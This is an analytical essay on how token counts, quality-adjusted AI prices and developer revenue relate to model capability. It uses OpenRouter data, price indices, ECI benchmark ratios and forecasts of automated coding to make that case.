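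Some of the extra tokens were useful, because the programmer no longer had to find the faulty code herself. Agents also became practical only once models could work through many steps without losing track of the task, so their spread is partly a result of better models. But a better model may also find the fault sooner. If it needed five steps instead of ten, the total would drop to about 41,000 tokens. Progress in AI can therefore raise or lower a token count.

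Search adds tokens that users didn't request. Google shows AI Overviews, which are summaries written by a model, above many of its search results, so the same query someone typed five years ago can now trigger a model run, whether or not they read the summary. eWeek's *Google I/O 2026* (2026) reports that AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users in May 2026. If each user triggered one summary a day, and each summary took 5,000 tokens (an assumption, since Google doesn't publish the number), the total would be 375 trillion tokens a month, or 12% of Google's total for May 2026 and more than three quarters of its total a year earlier.

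Falling costs make it easier to add AI answers by default. Pichai said Google cut the unit cost of serving Gemini by 78% over 2025. People do choose to use AI Mode, where queries are three times as long as traditional searches and nearly one in six uses voice or images. But by July 2026 Google had merged AI Mode and AI Overviews into one search product, which makes it harder to separate the answers people seek out from those shown by default.

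### One hundred trillion tokens on OpenRouter

Google's totals don't show what the requests were for. OpenRouter, which passes its customers' requests to more than 300 models from over 60 providers, records details of each request. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses those records to study over 100 trillion tokens from about two years, with most of the analysis covering November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers work for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. For comparison, Google processed 100 trillion tokens in less than three days in October 2025.

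The researchers had the time of each request, the model, the number of tokens read and written, and whether the model called a tool, but they did not see the text of any request. To find out what people used the models for, they relied on labels from a Google text classifier, which OpenRouter runs on about 0.25% of requests. The classifier reads only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and OpenRouter applies it only to requests from customers who agreed to share data in return for a discount.

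The average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens in early 2024 to over 6,000 in late 2025, and the average output from about 150 to 400. A request therefore used nearly four times as many tokens as before, so OpenRouter's count would have almost quadrupled even with the same number of requests. (A separate series in the study puts the average request at just over 5,400 tokens in late 2025, somewhat less than these two averages add up to.)

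On OpenRouter, about 94% of the tokens in the average request are text that the model reads. Longer prompts account for about 95% of the growth in tokens per request, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's view that reasoning is the main cause of rising counts. Aubakirova and colleagues attribute most of the growth in outputs to reasoning tokens, but outputs are a small part of the total. Reasoning may account for more of the tokens in Google's own products, where many people type short questions.

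Reasoning models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from almost zero in early 2025 to more than half by the end of the year. That share includes the prompts those models read. Reasoning itself is only part of the output, so judging by the averages, it made up at most about 6% of the tokens.

Programming caused most of the growth in prompt length. Programming requests often contain more than 20,000 input tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short. The study puts programming at about 11% of tokens in early 2025 and over 50% by late November. The early figure is less certain because consistent labels only became available in May.

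Token shares also overstate how often people use AI for programming. Programming prompts are three to four times as long as general ones, so if programming made up half of all tokens, it would make up only a fifth to a quarter of requests.

The other large category is roleplay, meaning interactive stories, games and conversations with invented characters. It made up about half of the tokens of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Those models handled about a third of OpenRouter's traffic by late 2025. Roleplay is real use, but its growth is poor evidence about the mathematics and programming skills that benchmarks focus on. The label "science" can also mislead, since 80% of the tokens in that category were about machine learning and AI.

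OpenRouter's customers aren't typical of everyone who uses AI. The data excludes companies' internal systems, models that people run on their own computers, and conversations in AI developers' own chat apps. It includes little of what large firms buy directly from developers. More than 80% of the tokens are in English. Free offers also distort the figures. The researchers left xAI out of their comparison of programming use by provider because it had given away a coding model for a while.

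Even so, the study gives a rough estimate of how much of Google's growth could have come from longer requests. Google's total rose about 330-fold between spring 2024 and May 2026. If its requests lengthened as much as OpenRouter's did, longer requests account for a factor of about four, and the number of requests must have grown more than 80-fold. But 80 times as many requests doesn't mean 80 times as many tasks, because the agent in the postcode example makes ten requests to answer one question, and each automatic search summary requires at least one request.

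### Better counts

Counting only paid output tokens would remove much of the inflation, because it would exclude free chat, the summaries in search results and the text that agents reread at every step. In the postcode example, the agent produces about eight times as many output tokens as the plain chat model, but uses 155 times as many tokens in total. Reasoning tokens would still inflate the count because developers bill for them as output, so developers would need to report them separately.

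Input also matters when the task is to read a long document. A developer could count each piece of input once per task, however often the model rereads it. The agent would then have used about 22,000 tokens instead of 132,000. Developers already have much of the information to do this, because they commonly store the results of processing repeated text (caching) and charge less for reusing them. Aubakirova and colleagues found that caching brings the prices customers pay well below list prices.

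The number of Google Cloud customers that had each processed more than a trillion tokens in the past year rose from 330 in April 2026 to nearly 500 in July, according to Pichai, but a firm can cross that threshold by switching from a chat model to agents without getting any more done. Google's revenue from products built on its generative AI models is stronger evidence of demand. It was nearly nine times as high in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, so customers were clearly paying for a good part of the growth in usage.

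The most informative figure would be tokens per completed task, which is tokens per attempt divided by the success rate. Aubakirova and colleagues make a similar point about prices, writing that attention is moving to "cost-per-successful-outcome".

If the ten-step agent succeeds in eight attempts out of ten, it uses about 165,000 tokens per completed task. A better model that takes five steps and succeeds in nine attempts out of ten uses about 46,000. Its developer would report 72% fewer tokens for the same number of repaired faults, which would look like a sharp fall in use.

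Dividing total tokens by tokens per completed task would give the number of tasks completed, which is much closer to what people want to know. But it is hard to decide when a task is complete. A programmer can run tests on a repaired checkout page, but someone has to read legal advice or a market analysis to judge whether it is good.

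## How do price changes distort revenue and usage figures?

Revenue is the quantity sold times the average price. In a hypothetical example, if a developer's token count grows sevenfold in a year while its revenue grows fourfold, its average price per token falls by 43%, to 4/7 of what it was.

The sevenfold rise in tokens doesn't show how much more customers got for their money, because a token from a better model can do more. Economists account for this with a quality-adjusted price, which here is the price of a fixed level of AI performance. Dividing revenue growth by the change in that price gives the growth in quality-adjusted output. If revenue rose fourfold and the quality-adjusted price fell to a tenth of its earlier level, output rose 4 ÷ 0.1 = 40-fold, with customers using seven times as many tokens and each token doing about 5.7 times as much. If the quality-adjusted price fell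 by only 43%, the same as the price per token, tokens had not improved and output rose sevenfold.

Revenue is the same in both cases, so inferring progress from revenue requires knowing how fast the quality-adjusted price is falling. Published estimates of that decline range from less than twofold to 900-fold a year.

### How researchers measure the price of capability

Most estimates track the price of the cheapest model that reaches a fixed benchmark score. Epoch AI did this in 2025 using prices per token. GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens when it came out in March 2023. By December 2024, Phi 4, a much smaller model, cost $0.12. It scored 53% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, compared with GPT-4's 33%. From its trend line, Epoch estimated that the price of matching GPT-4 on these questions fell 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, the rate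 varied from 9-fold to 900-fold a year, though Epoch warned that the fastest falls were recent and might not last.

A low price per token can mislead, because reasoning models use so many tokens. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, instead calculated what it cost to run each model on a whole benchmark, by multiplying its token prices by the tokens it used. They then fitted

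log(cost) = b₀ + b₁ × logit(score) + b₂ × t

where t is time and logit(s) = ln(s/(1 − s)) stretches the two ends of the score scale. The coefficient b₂ is the yearly change in cost at a constant score. The researchers dropped every model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and cost. Between April 2024 and November 2025, costs fell 5- to 10-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and on AIME, a mathematics competition. The average was similar on the software engineering benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but with only 19 models the estimate is very uncertain.

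Roodman and Bye (2026) also measure the price of a whole answer in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. On five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, they found that the lowest price of reaching a given score fell 47% each quarter, or 13-fold a year. In their main example, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

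That 725-fold fall equals about 80-fold a year, far above their average. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a score, at about 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar spread on GPQA Diamond, from 31-fold a year for the highest scores to 1.7-fold for the lowest. The right correction for a developer's revenue therefore depends on whether its customers buy new capabilities or old ones, such as sorting email, whose prices have already had most of their decline.

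Tracking the cheapest model also leaves out most of the market. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) covers the rest, using 21,024 list prices and a capability estimate for each model based on 64 benchmarks. Zhu first applies a matched-model index, which follows the prices of existing products from month to month. The price per token on this index fell only 7% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, because developers rarely cut the price of an old model and instead release a better one at a similar price.

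To include new models, Zhu uses a hedonic index, which relates price to quality:

log p = α + γC + δ(t)

Here p is a model's price per token, C is its capability, γ is how much price rises with capability, and δ(t) is a monthly term shared by all models. A fall in δ(t) is a fall in price at constant capability. That price fell by about 40% a year, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. The average list price of the models on sale rose over the same months, so the entire fall came from better models.

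Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, sorts models into tiers and finds similar rates. Prices fall 47% a year in the economy tier, halving every 1.1 years, and 36% a year in the middle tier, halving every 1.55 years.

The table applies the main estimates to the invented developer whose revenue grew fourfold.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in price | Growth in quality-adjusted output |
|---|---|---|
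| Zhu, existing models only | 7% | 4.3-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic index | 40% | 6.7-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 5- to 10-fold | 20- to 40-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 52-fold |

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue run rate grew 4.7-fold in 2025. The same price estimates imply that their quality-adjusted output grew between 5-fold and 61-fold.

Some of this gap arises because Zhu's index gives every model equal weight, regardless of how much it is used. He could test the effect on only 56 models, using OpenRouter's usage records for 2025. The quality-adjusted price of those models fell 7-fold that year with equal weights and about 22-fold when he weighted them by tokens. The larger falls in the table apply to customers who keep buying the same level of performance and switch whenever a cheaper model offers it, while customers who stay with one model get almost none of the saving.

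### The price of a completed task

Customers mostly care about what a finished piece of work costs. Zhu tried to measure that cost by multiplying each model's price by the output tokens it used on a fixed set of tests. He published a result in August 2026 and withdrew it in November because the data could not support it.

His revised estimates depend heavily on the window, the number of months in each regression. Longer windows need more data, so their results start later. With seven-month windows, whose results start in September 2025, the quality-adjusted price per task more than doubles each year. A single regression over the whole period from April 2025 gives a rise of 36% a year. Thirteen-month windows, whose results start in March 2026, give a fall of 38%. All three intervals include zero, so the price per task may have risen or fallen.

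The main weakness in Zhu's result is the token counts, which Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measured only once, in the summer of 2026. Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. He also had per-task prices for only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Epoch's data. His result therefore doesn't contradict the 13-fold fall.

The choice of months also affects Zhu's price per token. Half of the total fall happened in February and September 2025, when cheap, capable models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. From January to July 2026 the index did not fall. His first version included August 2026 and put the yearly fall at 52%. He later found that the August drop came from a change in how he collected prices.

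A reader commenting under Roodman and Bye's article argues that the price of finished work must fall more slowly than the price of a benchmark score, because real work also needs retries, software to support the model and a person to approve the result. This seems right, at least while people do the checking. If a task takes $1 of AI and $4 of someone's time, a 13-fold fall in the AI price lowers the total by only 18%, from $5 to about $4.08.

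### Why prices differ from value

Prices can fall because a developer has a new rival. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, which pushes its price towards the cost of running it, and the developer of a closed model of similar quality can't charge much more. To separate technical progress from competition, Gundlach and colleagues treat the fall in open-weight prices as technical and attribute the faster fall in closed models' prices to shrinking profit margins. After also removing the fall in hardware prices, they attribute about a threefold fall in prices per year to more efficient models and software.

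The split assumes that open and closed models improve at the same technical rate, which is hard to check. But competition clearly affects prices sometimes. Closed models that scored between 40% and 60% on GPQA Diamond suddenly became much cheaper, while open-weight models in the same range did not. Roodman and Bye suggest that developers may also charge a premium for a new capability and lose it as rivals catch up. In both cases, revenue per answer falls even though the answers are just as good.

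Customers on a flat subscription pay the same amount however much they use. Someone who pays $20 a month and uses 2 million tokens pays $10 per million. If she starts using agents and uses 40 million, she pays 50 cents per million, and the developer's revenue doesn't change. If serving her now costs $35, the developer loses $15 a month on her. *The Drugs Are Taking Hold* (2025) quotes the writer Ethan Ding on why a start-up might begin with this kind of subscription. He argues that consumers won't pay more than $20 a month, so the start-up charges what the service costs and gives up profit in order to grow. His argument is about strategy and isn't based on measured losses.

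If investors cover part of the cost, low prices overstate technical progress. Nils Lehr, another reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suspected that the price curve would be much flatter if it included AI companies' losses. How much flatter depends on where the losses come from, because a company can make money on every answer and still lose billions training its next model. Only losses on the answers themselves mean that today's prices are too low to last.

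Free use lowers the average price even when paying customers pay the same as before. If free tokens rise from half to three quarters of a developer's total, its revenue per token halves. This could explain some of the 43% fall in the opening example.

Revenue also leaves out consumer surplus, the difference between the most a buyer would pay and what she does pay. A translator who would pay up to $200 a month for a $20 plan has a surplus of $180. If a better model raises her limit to $300 and competition holds the price at $20, her surplus rises to $280 while revenue stays the same.

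To measure this, researchers need to know the most that people would pay, and people have little reason to answer carefully when no money is at stake. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised AI models, used a method that rewards honesty. Participants talked to four assistants and bid for a weekly subscription to each. The researchers then picked one assistant at random, and anyone whose bid at least matched the cost of providing it could subscribe at that cost. A participant who values the assistant at £5 gains nothing by bidding £2, because she would miss out if the subscription cost £3. If she bids £8, she may pay £7, which is more than the subscription is worth to her. Repeating such an experiment every year with a representative sample and the newest models would show whether surplus grows faster than revenue.

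The cost of human labour gives a rough sense of how large the gap between revenue and value could be. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. If a person would charge $100 for a task, the developer would receive about $3. But the buyer may gain far less than $97, because the model fails half the time on tasks of that length, someone has to check the work, and many customers would never have paid a person $100 to do it.

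### How revenue and capability can move in opposite directions

Revenue can rise without better models if developers charge more, for example because renting chips has become more expensive. It can also rise if a developer starts putting advertisements next to free answers, which earns money from existing use.

A shift to more expensive models is harder to interpret. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching any given score fell. A customer who always picks the best model could therefore pay several times as much for the same number of tasks. That choice suggests that the more expensive model is better, but the size of the bill doesn't show how much better.

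Higher spending also accounts for part of the benchmark trend. Gundlach and colleagues found that GPQA Diamond scores improved about half as fast when they held the cost of running the test constant. The effect was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. When a model uses more computing power per answer, both its score and the customer's bill can go up. Revenue and benchmark scores would then rise together even if developers had found no more efficient way to produce a good answer.

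Revenue can also fall while models improve. Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 costs less than Opus 5, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and that Anthropic says it matches the larger Fable 5.1 on many tasks. A customer who switches from Opus 5 and uses the same number of tokens gets a better model and pays Anthropic less.

When prices fall, total revenue can rise or fall depending on how strongly buyers respond. If the quality-adjusted price falls by a factor of f and the price elasticity of demand is ε, the quantity sold rises by a factor of f^ε and revenue is multiplied by f^(ε − 1). With a tenfold price fall and an elasticity of 1.6, quantity rises 40-fold and revenue fourfold, as in the opening example. With an elasticity of 0.8, quantity still rises more than sixfold, but revenue falls by 37%.

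Price cuts are poor evidence of weak demand, which would show up instead in the quantity sold. Talking Points Memo's *Losing Money But Making It Up in Volume* quotes a newsletter from The Information reporting that Anthropic and OpenAI cut prices on their newest models by as much as half, while Microsoft, Amazon and others offered discounts to keep customers from leaving for those two. Talking Points Memo concludes that demand must be lacking, since prices are falling while AI gets more expensive to build. But the cost of answering a question is separate from the cost of building a data centre or training a model, and it has been falling fast. That alone would lower prices, and strong competition would lower them further.

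### Correcting for quality without assuming the answer

The obvious fix is to divide revenue by a quality-adjusted price index and compare the result with benchmark trends. With an index like Zhu's, however, the comparison is circular. In logarithms, his formula gives

output growth = revenue growth − change in average price + γ × change in capability

The last term, capability, comes from benchmark scores. Suppose customers spent the same amount two years in a row. In Zhu's data the average price rose by 0.07 a year and the capability term was 0.58, so output growth would be 0 − 0.07 + 0.58 = 0.51, or about 67%. That growth would come entirely from the benchmark scores, so it would not be independent evidence that models had improved, though it might seem to be.

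The hedonic method uses some market evidence, because γ is estimated from prices. If models with higher scores cost no more than others, γ would be zero and the correction would disappear. In Zhu's main estimate, a model one standard deviation more capable typically costs about 75% more, so the scores are related to something that developers charge for. That could be usefulness or the higher cost of running a larger model.

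Methods that track the cheapest model at a fixed score assume that two models with equal scores are equally useful. That assumption can fail because developers can tune models to well-known tests, a problem that Epoch's researchers acknowledge, according to Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless*. If a small model is better at the test than at the work the test is meant to represent, the price of reaching a given score falls faster than the price of getting that work done.

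Zhu's results also show how sensitive the correction is to the choice of benchmarks. His scale uses ten benchmarks to link older models to newer ones. Six of them behaved differently for models released in different years, possibly because some models' training data included the questions. Removing those six barely changed the ranking of models (the correlation was 0.998), but it reduced the estimated yearly price fall from 59% to 32% when Zhu took the capability estimates at face value. A price index depends on the size of the capability gaps between models, which can change even when the ranking doesn't.

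An independent index would use the results of real work instead of test scores. Suppose a company uses AI to answer customers' questions, and its old model resolves 60 out of 100 for $12, or 20 cents per resolved question. In the same month, it tries a new model on similar questions, which resolves 80 out of 100 for $12, or 15 cents each. The price of a resolved question has fallen by 25%. A statistician could collect such comparisons from many firms whenever a new model came out, weight them by spending and chain them together over time. She would need the prices firms actually pay, because large customers often get discounts from list prices, which were all Zhu had. She would also need new token counts every month.

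Economists can also infer quality from what customers choose. Suppose a new model enters the market and the existing ones keep a share λ of all spending. If the existing prices stay the same, a standard economic model of demand implies that the quality-adjusted price index falls to λ^(1/(σ − 1)) times its old value, where σ measures how easily buyers substitute one model for another. If the new model takes 40% of spending, the index falls by 12% when σ is 5 and by 23% when σ is 3. This calculation uses no benchmark scores, but σ is hard to estimate, and customers may have switched because of marketing or because they read a benchmark table.

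Comparing the cost of the same job across models also fails when no earlier model could do the job. The old price was effectively whatever a person charged, or infinite if nobody could do it. A price index built from tasks that earlier models could already do would therefore leave out AI's new abilities, which are a large part of what people mean by progress.

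## Does revenue rise in step with benchmark scores?

Some researchers compare revenue with a capability index without correcting for prices. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, reported that AI revenue had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI. A stable ratio would be good evidence that the index measures something customers pay for, but so far the ratio has varied a lot. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue grew at a rate of tenfold per 33 ECI points or so in 2024 and tenfold per 14 or so in the first months of 2026, and the two companies' separate ratios are even further apart.

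### How the AI Futures Project uses the ratio

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, want to forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. They define this as an AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. One of their three methods treats the leading model developer's revenue as an exponential function of the ECI. With the ratio they observed, this is

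R = R₀ × 10^((C − C₀)/15)

where R is the run rate, C is the frontier ECI, and R₀ and C₀ are their present values. Each ECI point then adds about 17% to revenue.

The forecasters guess how much the leading developer will earn when it reaches the milestone, then use the curve to convert that revenue into an ECI score. The rest of their model forecasts when the frontier will reach that score, based on effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for better methods. They prefer this to extrapolating revenue over time because the forecast then changes if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up AI research.

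Suppose, for illustration, that the milestone corresponds to revenue of $1 trillion a year. Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion in August 2026, when the group put the frontier at 161. Revenue would have to grow 15.4-fold, which corresponds to a gain of 15 × log₁₀(15.4) ≈ 18 points. At the group's rate of 15 points a year, that would take about 14 months. Raising the threshold fivefold, to $5 trillion, would add only eight or nine months at this growth rate.

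The assumed growth rate matters more. Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but the AI Futures Project expects growth to slow and uses a median of five- to sevenfold a year. If the ECI rises 15 points a year, revenue then grows tenfold for every 18 to 21 points. The group acknowledges that its curve leaves out the share of computing power used to serve customers and the profit margin on serving them. Even if both stayed constant, revenue might not grow exponentially with the ECI. The group allows for all this by judgement when it chooses its parameters.

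Their second method extrapolates METR's time horizon to the length an Automated Coder would need. Nobody knows what that length is, and the group isn't sure that any finite horizon would be enough.

The third method, which they trust most, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are that uplift is 2 today, that the excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that uplift will be 20 at the milestone. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. But today's uplift is uncertain. Anthropic's employees estimated theirs at 4 in an April 2026 survey, while METR measured 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thinks understated the effect.

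All three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo considers some reason for more confidence. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same forecast of effective compute, and the same people guessed their parameters. The forecasters acknowledge they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing, though they mostly guessed the parameters before looking at the results.

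Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) also changed their minds within three months. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they moved their forecast for a more demanding milestone, the automation of AI research, to 2027, mainly because of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration they inferred from that assessment, even with the most aggressive author's parameters. None of the simple extrapolations in the November summary uses revenue.

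### Testing the ratio

The table below compares frontier scores published by Epoch AI with the combined run rates compiled by You and Bye. The last column divides the rise in the ECI by the base-10 logarithm of revenue growth. For 2024, log₁₀(6.5/2.1) = 0.49 and 16.2/0.49 = 33.

| Period | Frontier ECI | Rise | Combined run rate | log₁₀ of growth | ECI points per tenfold revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
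| 2024 | 126.5 to 142.7 | 16.2 | $2.1B to $6.5B | 0.49 | 33 |
| 2025 | 142.7 to 155.1 | 12.4 | $6.5B to $30B | 0.66 | 19 |
| January to August 2026 | 155.1 to 162.5 | 7.4 | $30B to $105B | 0.54 | 14 |

The first score is for Claude 3 Opus, which came out a few weeks into 2024. The scores from other editions of the index are 34, 18 and 14.

The ratio fell because revenue growth sped up while growth in the index did not. Revenue grew 3.1-fold in 2024 and at a rate of 7.5-fold a year in 2026. The frontier ECI rose by 16 points in 2024, 12 in 2025 and at a rate of about 12 a year in 2026.

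Measurement error could explain part of the change. The 90% interval for Claude Fable 5, the last model in the table, runs from 159.3 to 165.8, which puts the 2026 ratio anywhere from 8 to 20 points per tenfold increase. The drop from 19 to 14 could therefore be noise. The drop from 33 is too large to be noise, since a ratio of 33 would require the frontier to have risen by 18 points between January and August.

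A ratio estimated from one period should also predict revenue in the next. The 2024 ratio predicts 2.4-fold growth in 2025, about half the actual 4.7-fold. The 2025 ratio predicts a combined run rate of $75 billion in August 2026, but the actual figure was $105 billion. The AI Futures Project's 15 points predict 3.1-fold growth in 2026 to August, close to the actual 3.5-fold, but they predict 12-fold growth for 2024, almost four times the actual growth.

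Benchmark scores had previously predicted too little revenue, but since August they have predicted too much. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, which was 3.5 points above Claude Fable 5, so the 2026 ratio would put combined revenue at about $190 billion. It had reached only about $131 billion by the autumn, or 36 points per tenfold increase in revenue. The 36-point figure is very rough because the 3.5-point gap is within the scores' margin of error and computing shortages may have held sales back.

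### Whose revenue?

The AI Futures Project models the leading developer's revenue, while You and Bye add the revenue of two companies. Other choices are just as reasonable. The ratios below all use the same frontier scores.

| ECI points per tenfold revenue | 2024 | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 34 | 22 | 27 |
| Anthropic | 16 | 13 | 9 |
| Both combined | 33 | 19 | 14 |
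| Leading developer | 34 | 22 | 15 |

Anthropic's revenue rose from $1 billion to $9 billion in 2025, so the ratio for that year is 12.4/log₁₀(9) = 13. Anthropic's figure for 2024 assumes the tenfold growth that the AI Futures Project describes. OpenAI was the leading developer until Anthropic overtook it in 2026.

The 15-point ratio is close to Anthropic's results in 2024 and 2025 but far from those of OpenAI, the leading developer in both years. It fits the leading developer only in 2026, because the leader changed. If OpenAI had stayed ahead with the same sales, the ratio for that period would have been 27.

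The industry's frontier score is also a questionable measure for a single company, because a company's sales depend on how its models compare with its rivals' models. Anthropic could gain revenue by catching up even if the frontier stood still. An index of coding alone might track Anthropic's revenue better than the overall ECI, because Claude Fable 5.1 leads in software engineering on Lee's sub-scores.

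Adding the companies' revenue together creates a different problem, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the total's growth rate rises even if neither company's does. Suppose two companies start at $6 billion and $1 billion and grow 3.5-fold and tenfold a year. Their total grows 4.4-fold in the first year, 5.6-fold in the second and 7.2-fold in the third.

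This effect explains part of the acceleration in 2026. If both companies had kept growing at those rates from the end of 2025, their combined total would have been about $84 billion in mid-August, equivalent to growth of about 5.2-fold a year. The actual total was $105 billion because Anthropic reached $65 billion instead of the expected $38 billion, while OpenAI was somewhat below its expected level.

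Todd proposed watching Anthropic's growth once it had most of the field's revenue. If Anthropic kept growing tenfold a year, the whole field would be accelerating, and if it slowed to OpenAI's pace, it had mostly been taking market share. Anthropic's revenue grew from $65 billion at the end of July to $81 billion at the end of October, a rate of 2.4-fold a year, which is slower than even OpenAI's long-run rate. But three months is a short test, and Anthropic may have lacked the computing power to sell more.

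### Why two rising lines always seem to match

On the four dates in the first table, the logarithm of combined revenue has a correlation of 0.98 with the ECI and 0.99 with the date, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. The date therefore predicts revenue slightly better than the ECI does. The correlation with the ECI is also high even though the slope of the relation more than doubled over the period, so it is not strong evidence that revenue rises in step with benchmark scores.

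Any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate like this, whatever their causes. Suppose the ECI follows C = a + bt and revenue follows log R = c + dt, where t is time. Eliminating t gives

log R = c + (d/b)(C − a)

which is an exact relation between revenue and capability even if neither affects the other. The slope d/b is only the ratio of two growth rates. London's total rainfall since January 2024 would also correlate closely with AI revenue, and one could calculate how many millimetres it takes for revenue to grow tenfold.

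Statisticians deal with this by comparing changes. If capability drives revenue, revenue should grow unusually fast when capability rises unusually fast, perhaps after a delay. There are only three periods to compare, and they suggest the opposite, since the frontier ECI rose most in 2024, when revenue grew least.

A lasting change of pace would be a better test. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% in October 2024. The nearest change in OpenAI's revenue growth was a sharp slowdown around the end of 2023. Combined revenue accelerated later. Its logarithm grew 1.8 times as fast in 2026 as in 2024, which is close to the increase in the ECI's pace. The two changes would line up well if revenue lagged the ECI by two years, but the data contain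 no evidence for that delay over any other.

METR found that Anthropic's own version of the ECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The logarithm of Anthropic's revenue grew about 1.5 times as fast in the first seven months of 2026 as in 2025, but only 1.2 times as fast over the first ten months. Because both measures sped up, they give better evidence that capability and revenue are linked than two steady trends would. But capability accelerated more than revenue did, perhaps partly because some of the gains came from unreleased models.

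### The coding-agent surge

The clearest link between a particular capability and revenue is the surge in Anthropic's revenue after it released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. You and Bye suggest that coding agents reached a critical threshold around that time. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to $19 billion in March and over $47 billion in May. Its coding agent, Claude Code, had an annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion by early February, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). That was under a fifth of Anthropic's total, but coding probably accounted for a larger share because other companies also build programming tools on Claude.

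The frontier ECI shows no matching acceleration, and Epoch AI fits a single straight line to it from September 2024 onwards. The AI Futures Project did find that coding agents improved faster than it had expected during those months. Todd also notes that Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in two months on Anthropic's index, which he thinks gives more weight to agentic coding. But Mythos can't have started the revenue surge, because Anthropic began using it internally only in late February, after the run rate had reached $14 billion.

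Revenue can also jump while capability improves smoothly. In an invented example, a programmer needs one hour for a short task and four hours for a long one. An agent needs 50 steps for the short task and 200 for the long one, and any wrong step ruins the attempt. Instructing the agent and checking its work takes her a quarter of the time the task would take by hand. If the agent fails, she does the task herself.

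| Reliability per step | Success on the short task | Time saved | Success on the long task | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 22% | −2 minutes | 0.2% | −59 minutes |
| 99% | 61% | 21 minutes | 13% | −28 minutes |
| 99.5% | 78% | 32 minutes | 37% | 28 minutes |

At 97% reliability per step, the agent wastes her time on both short and long tasks. At 99%, it becomes worth paying for on short tasks, though a benchmark of single steps would show a gain of only two points. The rise to 99.5% helps much less on short tasks, but the agent now saves time on long ones too.

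You and Bye describe two possible explanations for the surge, and either could hold in this example. In the first, coding agents becoming useful was a one-time change, and revenue growth will fall as programmers finish adopting them. Something similar happened after ChatGPT. OpenAI's revenue rose from a reported $28 million in 2022 to an annualized $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. In the second, each new level of capability starts its own wave of adoption, as the long tasks do in the example, so revenue can keep growing fast as long as models improve.

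Which reading is right depends on how much valuable work is just beyond what current models can do, which the ECI doesn't measure. You and Bye mention large projects and white-collar work outside programming as possible next thresholds. Current models still can't do some of that work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

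OpenAI's figures fit neither reading well. If frontier models in general had crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, OpenAI's revenue should have surged too, but it fell below trend in the second quarter of 2026 before rising by about half in the third. The threshold may have applied to Anthropic's product more than to AI in general, or OpenAI may have reached it later. Anthropic's slower growth since July favours the first reading, unless a lack of computing power caused it. A better test would be for researchers to name in advance a kind of work that models can't yet do, then check whether revenue growth speeds up again once they can, because the case for Opus 4.5 rests on an explanation that people chose after seeing the revenue.

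### Can revenue growth forecast transformative AI?

Some people also use revenue to forecast when AI will transform the whole economy. Todd calls revenue his favourite "benchmark" because it is the hardest to game. A developer can train a model on questions that resemble a test, but paying customers are probably getting something useful. He accepts that price can differ from value, but expects value to be higher because competition from open-weight models keeps prices down.

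He is right that optimising for a test doesn't directly produce sales. But companies can still make revenue look larger by how they count it, as the confusion over OpenAI's $70 billion showed. Revenue is also less specific than a test score, since either a better model or a larger sales team can raise it. It is therefore better evidence that AI is useful than that AI is improving at a particular rate.

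In *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, Schubert (2026) argues that revenue growth may be the most direct evidence that AI will make up a large part of the economy within ten years. He thinks the charge of hype applies more to investments and valuations than to consumption, since people who use AI every day are in a good position to judge its value. He places the burden of proof on anyone who expects revenue growth to slow dramatically.

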